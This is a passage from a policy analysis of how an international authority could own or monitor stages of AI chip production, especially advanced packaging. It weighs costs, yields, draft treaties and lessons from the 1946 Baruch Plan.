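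Epoch AI describes Huawei's near-term plans as "largely a packaging roadmap". Huawei intends to quadruple its chips' performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only 20%. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain has to come from more silicon in each chip. If all of it did, and Huawei kept its present die size, it would have to join six or seven logic dies in each package instead of two. With memory, such a package might be nearly as large as the biggest TSMC makes this year.

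This suggests that Huawei sees packaging as open to it. But the plan is weaker evidence of skill than the chips Huawei has already shipped, because Huawei cannot buy EUV machines and has few other ways to improve its chips. Epoch AI warns that Huawei's production and costs will depend heavily on whether its packaging partners can keep yields high.

### Why larger packages fail more often

Each extra die or stack adds another chance of a bad connection. Silicon and the materials around it also expand by different amounts when heated, so a package can bend and break its joints. This bending is harder to control in larger packages.

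TSMC's CoWoS yield exceeds 98%, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). In a package of ten parts, this means each part attaches successfully about 99.8% of the time. A success rate of 96.5% per part would give the 70% yield that Grunewald and Akula assumed for Chinese packaging. The table shows the yield at both rates for packages of different sizes, assuming failures are independent.

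| Parts in the package | Yield at 99.8% per part | Yield at 96.5% per part |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (two logic dies, four stacks) | 99% | 81% |
| 10 (two logic dies, eight stacks) | 98% | 70% |
| 20 (four logic dies, sixteen stacks) | 96% | 49% |

Huawei's strategy of adding dies would therefore become expensive if its partners' skills did not improve. For present designs, though, the handicap is modest enough that a determined state could tolerate it for years. From the same supply of dies and memory, a packager with a 70% yield makes 29% fewer chips than one with a 98% yield. Inexperience reduces output far more in a fab, where the phone-chip process in the opening example would produce only six or seven good large dies per wafer instead of 42.

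### Chips that avoid the step

Some AI chips, such as Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips, need no interposer. They have a single logic die, with ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board around it. The memory in Huawei's 950PR also appears to sit too far from the logic for HBM connections, although a plant still has to join the chip's two logic dies. An authority that controlled only CoWoS-type packaging could not stop people from buying such chips in large numbers.

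Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, so it has no separate dies to join. Its fab prints wires across the narrow strips where a saw would normally cut, and spare processing units replace defective ones. The memory is SRAM on the same silicon, so there are no HBM stacks to attach. The finished wafer needs unusual mounting and cooling, but not a CoWoS line. However, SRAM takes up a lot of area, which limits how much a country could gain from this design.

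Engineers are also working on cheaper interposers. Glass interposers cost much less to make than silicon ones, but they bend about ten times as much, according to *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025). This bending makes large glass packages impractical for now.

### What the authority would have to buy

TSMC runs 11 advanced packaging plants, all in Taiwan, and plans one in Arizona. At about $10,000 a wafer, 1.3 million wafers would bring in $13 billion a year. If 40% of that were profit and the authority paid 25 times annual profit, as in the ASML estimate, the business would cost about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of ASML's price. The authority would also need the advanced lines of ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and the Chinese packagers.

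There is no good public figure for the cost of one plant. TSMC's converted factory, running at 40,000 wafers a month, would have sales of about $4.8 billion a year. If building and equipping it cost two years of sales, the total would be under $10 billion, compared with $20–30 billion for a large leading-edge fab. This estimate is plausible because TrendForce reports that packaging needs less capital and cheaper equipment than advanced fabs.

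The plants would be fairly simple to separate from the rest of TSMC. The authority could receive dies and memory from their current makers and return finished chips to the designers, without becoming responsible for making the world's phone processors. Experienced staff are also spread across several companies and countries, so the authority could replace people who left more easily than it could at a fab.

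An authority that owned the packaging plants would still depend on suppliers. TSMC's head of packaging said in August that the shortage of the film-insulated substrates under the chips might soon be the industry's worst after memory, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS": ABF Substrate Shortage May Be Second Only to Memory* (2026). Taiwan's government would also have to agree to the transfer, and TSMC would be giving up a service its largest customers need.

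### Easy to take over, easy to rebuild

An authority might choose packaging because it could take over the plants soon and use them at once. The plants are relatively cheap and serve few other industries, and halting work there would stop chip shipments sooner than halting any earlier stage. If governments reached an agreement during a crisis, those advantages might matter more than how long the control lasted. The authority could count every chip from the first week, and it might use the following year to acquire fabs or memory plants.

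The conditions that make the transfer easy also help a government that wants to get around it. Such a government could hire from the same pool of engineers, print interposers on old machines and buy tools from many suppliers. Ownership might give the authority one and a half to two years of control against a country with no advanced packaging. It would give much less against a country that already had plants the authority did not own.

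A secret plant could also be very small. At 16 chips per wafer and a 70% yield, it could make 100,000 Blackwell-sized chips a year, equivalent to about 390,000 H100s, from only about 750 wafers a month. That is less than 2% of the expected output of TSMC's converted factory. Inspectors would have little chance of recognising such a plant from outside. But its operators would need 286,000 good logic dies and 1.1 million memory stacks a year, and for chips of this quality they would have to get most of those parts from a few known factories.

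## Owning one stage compared with monitoring several

Published proposals for controlling AI chips would leave every stage with its present owner and monitor several stages at once. They rely on checks at one stage to help detect violations at another. For example, inspectors would struggle to spot a small secret packaging plant, but they might notice logic dies and memory stacks going missing from the few factories that make them.

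### What published proposals do with the supply chain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. An international technical body would monitor the plants that make HBM and logic dies, the later testing, packaging and assembly, and key inputs such as EUV machines. The body would track each new chip until it reached a declared data centre. Plants could keep making AI chips only if the body could track their output.

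The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Member countries could normally buy AI chips from one another, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. Without this rule, a country could join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then withdraw. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

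The approval rule would give the two governments much of the power they would get by buying ASML, without requiring either to spend €500 billion. The United States could block an EUV delivery to Shanghai, and China could block one to TSMC's plant in Arizona. However, the draft leaves members free to trade equipment for making other advanced chips, and EUV machines can print those as well as AI chips. The negotiators would have to decide which rule covered EUV machines, and the council's power over ASML would depend on that decision.

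Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including this draft. The table shows how many of the eight include each main measure for new chips.

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Registry of where chips are | 7 |
| Tracking of chips from production | 6 |
| Inspections of fabs | 3 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |

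Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes no proposal for an authority to own a stage of production. They favour tracking chips from the fab onwards, refusing transfers to anyone outside the system and halting any fab that inspectors could not track. They expect this to be technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt all production if tracking failed. But they do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which include most of the obstacles to transferring a stage to an authority.

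Proposals that invoke the Baruch Plan, the 1946 plan for international control of nuclear facilities and supply chains, do not choose a stage either. *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, with which the activist Rufo Guerreschi launched the coalition he leads, does not specify which part of the chip supply chain should come under international control. An earlier article of his, *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium*, proposes a group of states and companies on which the superpowers would depend for AI. It lists ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf as unique assets but does not propose that the group own any particular stage. The coalition now concentrates on persuading people close to President Trump to support a treaty led by the United States and China.

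*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, but acknowledge how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

### Why monitoring is easier to start

A monitoring body would not have to run anything, since existing companies would keep their engineers and suppliers. An authority that bought a fab would have to take over all its supplier relationships at once, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

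Taiwan's government would also have to concede less under monitoring than under ownership. Taiwan does not belong to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan might well accept inspectors at TSMC even if it refused to give up the company.

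The number of sites to monitor is manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, puts the number of fabs needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. A 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors wait outside each other's former missile plants and weigh or x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Logic dies are far too small for that method, so inspectors would have to go inside the fabs.

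### How several stages check one another

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 need 11.8 million logic dies. Suppose a fab's managers secretly sold 200,000 good dies to an outside packaging plant, enough for 100,000 chips. Inspectors who compared the fab's records with those of the legitimate packaging plants would find that the fab had made 11.8 million good dies but the plants had received only 11.6 million. An authority that owned only the packaging plants would see 11.6 million dies arrive and would have no reason to expect more.

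The managers could hide the gap by recording the missing dies as defective. The fab's reported yield would then fall from 70% to just under 69%, which could easily pass for normal variation. But the buyer would also need 800,000 memory stacks, so someone at a memory maker, probably in another country, would have to falsify records too.

This protection is much weaker where one government has power over every stage. Accelerators for American companies usually combine dies from Taiwan with memory from South Korea, so the two governments would have to cheat together. China has its own logic fabs, memory makers and packaging plants, and its government could order all of them to keep matching false accounts. Inspectors there would have to rely more on their own measurements than on comparing records.

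### What monitoring leaves with the present owners

Monitored companies would still make money from every extra chip, as TSMC did when its dies reached Huawei. Tracking each chip to its data centre would make such diversions harder, but the inspectors would still depend on information from companies that wanted to sell more chips.

The 1946 board also doubted that an agency that only policed others could attract good scientists or recognise new dangers. The same worry applies to chips, because a process can change within months and an inspector who has never run a fab may not know which changes matter. A monitoring agency could hire people from the industry, but their knowledge would slowly go out of date.

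Monitoring would do little to stop a government from withdrawing, because the government could expel the inspectors and keep its fabs running. Ownership would not prevent withdrawal either, because the government could seize the authority's plants, as the 1946 board acknowledged. A seizure would be a more obvious breach than a dispute about inspectors' access, so other governments might react sooner. But in both cases the government would have working factories and most of the people who knew how to run them.

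The 1946 board proposed spreading plants among countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. The draft treaty's equipment rule would tend to keep chip factories where they are now. This limits how much any one country could gain by leaving the treaty, but China might see the rule as a way to preserve its present disadvantage. Hatz cites a similar lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance.

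### When an unauthorised plant would be a warning sign

The 1946 argument that any mine outside the authority's control would be a "red light", or warning sign, requires only that the authority have an exclusive right to operate mines, which a licensing system can also provide. The draft treaty already has a similar rule, under which a plant that made AI chips without monitoring would be in breach even if it sold them all to hospitals.

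The harder problem is recognising such a plant. In 1946, a uranium mine could be identified by the ore it produced, but a chip factory can make many different products. Past arms control has managed technology with both military and civilian uses when outsiders could tell the two uses apart, or when inspections would reveal little beyond what inspectors were checking.

Naval treaties in 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because heavy guns and armour made warships easy to recognise. A uranium enrichment plant looks much the same whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside. Many governments accept this because nuclear sites are fairly separate from the rest of their economies and armed forces. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in the 1970s and 1980s. These weapons were hard to recognise, since a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to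 repair it could also sabotage it, and inspections might have exposed many other military systems.

These cases concern weapons more than factories, so they are only a rough guide. The stages of chip production differ on both points.

| Stage | Can inspectors recognise AI production? | What else would they see? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Only by checking what a fab prints with them | Expansion plans of most advanced chipmakers |
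| Leading-edge fabs | Usually from the layout, but not from the building | Unreleased chips for phones, PCs and servers |
| HBM | Easily, once the dies are stacked | Ordinary memory made in the same fabs |
| Advanced packaging | Usually, from the size and contents of the package | Some server processors and networking chips |

An exclusive right would therefore be most practical for HBM stacking and advanced packaging. The authority could ban everyone else from this work and still leave the supply of ordinary electronics to other companies. If it claimed the same right over leading-edge fabs, it would have to make the world's phone and PC processors. If it let other companies make those, the existence of an outside fab would no longer be a violation. Inspectors would have to check which chips the fab was making, which is the kind of work the 1946 board had hoped to avoid at mines.

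Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect little disruption to other products because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised arithmetic units. These features identify most finished accelerators today, but a logic die has no memory attached when it leaves the fab, and Huawei's 950PR never gets any HBM. The draft acknowledges that the identifying features would change as chip designs changed.

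A warning sign also has to be visible. A packaging plant that made 100,000 accelerators a year could be small enough to escape notice, while a large fab is hard to hide, but its operator could claim to be making phone chips. The 1946 board did not face this trade-off with uranium mines, which were fairly conspicuous and hard to explain away.

A complete halt in production would be easier to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. They think governments already have the technology to confirm that a fab has shut down, for example from satellite images and electricity use. They rate inspections of working fabs as less ready. Governments would need those inspections if the pause covered only AI chips and the same lines kept making phone processors.

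### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Sastry and colleagues compare chip fabrication with uranium mining, and AI training with enrichment. In their comparison, fabs make the chips that data centres use to produce a model, much as mines supply the uranium that enrichment plants turn into fuel or bomb material. An authority modelled on the 1946 plan would then own data centres as well as fabs. Fabs look more like enrichment plants only if the aim is to limit chips themselves, however people use them.

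The comparison with nuclear technology is encouraging because chip production is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues report that each item on one international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only one. But they note that a chip is more like an enrichment centrifuge than the uranium inside it, because it processes data and can then be used again.

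An authority that halted production would therefore have to deal with the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, nearly 12 million would still work after five years. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the total to particular companies, but perhaps a million could remain unaccounted for even after further work.

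No form of control over production would reveal the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s or more, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Once every new chip was under control, though, governments would need to search only for those existing hidden chips.

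Bomb-makers also cannot design around their need for uranium, a natural element, whereas engineers can change what a chip needs. Huawei has dropped HBM from one model, and Cerebras avoids both HBM and CoWoS. An authority that owned only one of those stages would encourage other chip designers to avoid it too. The draft treaty addresses this by defining large groups of chips mainly by computing power, so a new design would not escape control by leaving out a part. It would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them. Such research might be harder to police than a factory, especially in companies that also design phone processors.

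Smuggled chips are harder to detect than smuggled uranium because they give off no radiation. Trained models are also easy to copy, and a government that obtained a copy could run it with far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Controlling chip production therefore works best before dangerous models exist and spread.

### Owning one stage and licensing the rest

An authority could combine ownership with monitoring. It could follow the UN commission's 1946 rule, which was to inspect a stage if outsiders could track the material and to manage it if they could not.

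The hardest thing to track in chipmaking is which parts work, so the authority could own only the testing lines at licensed factories. Its staff would decide which dies and packages pass, record those and destroy the rest. This would be a much smaller purchase than a whole stage. But factories use test results to improve their yields, so the authority would have to share the results quickly or production would suffer.

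In a larger version, the authority would own all advanced packaging and license the fabs and memory makers that supply it. For example, a licence could require a fab to submit the layout of every large die, admit inspectors to its tests and send all its AI dies to the authority. Memory makers' licences could allow them to sell HBM only to the authority. The fabs and memory makers could still make phone processors and ordinary memory for their usual customers.

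This arrangement would make violations easier to recognise at a stage the authority did not own. HBM has few uses outside AI, so it would be suspicious for anyone else to hold loose stacks. The fab licences would also cover chips that avoid HBM or conventional packaging, as long as their makers used a licensed fab. The authority's engineers would learn what yields and defects are normal by handling parts from every licensed company. They could then inspect those companies more competently than an agency that ran no plants.

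The authority would still face a transfer problem at the stage it owned, and a government could still build factories outside the system. Ownership would also give the authority a financial interest in the industry it was meant to limit. On the earlier assumptions, TSMC's packaging business alone would earn about $5 billion a year. An authority that paid its staff from that income would have a reason to approve more chips. Governments could remove this incentive by taking the profits and funding the authority separately, as the draft treaty does for its technical body.

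The authority could begin by placing inspectors at every stage, before buying anything, and use their records to learn where the accounts were least reliable. Governments might decide that ownership was unnecessary if the inspectors could follow every part. Otherwise, the authority would already have people inside the plants it needed to take over. The companies and their governments would also have time to prepare, so the original agreement would have to provide for any later transfer.
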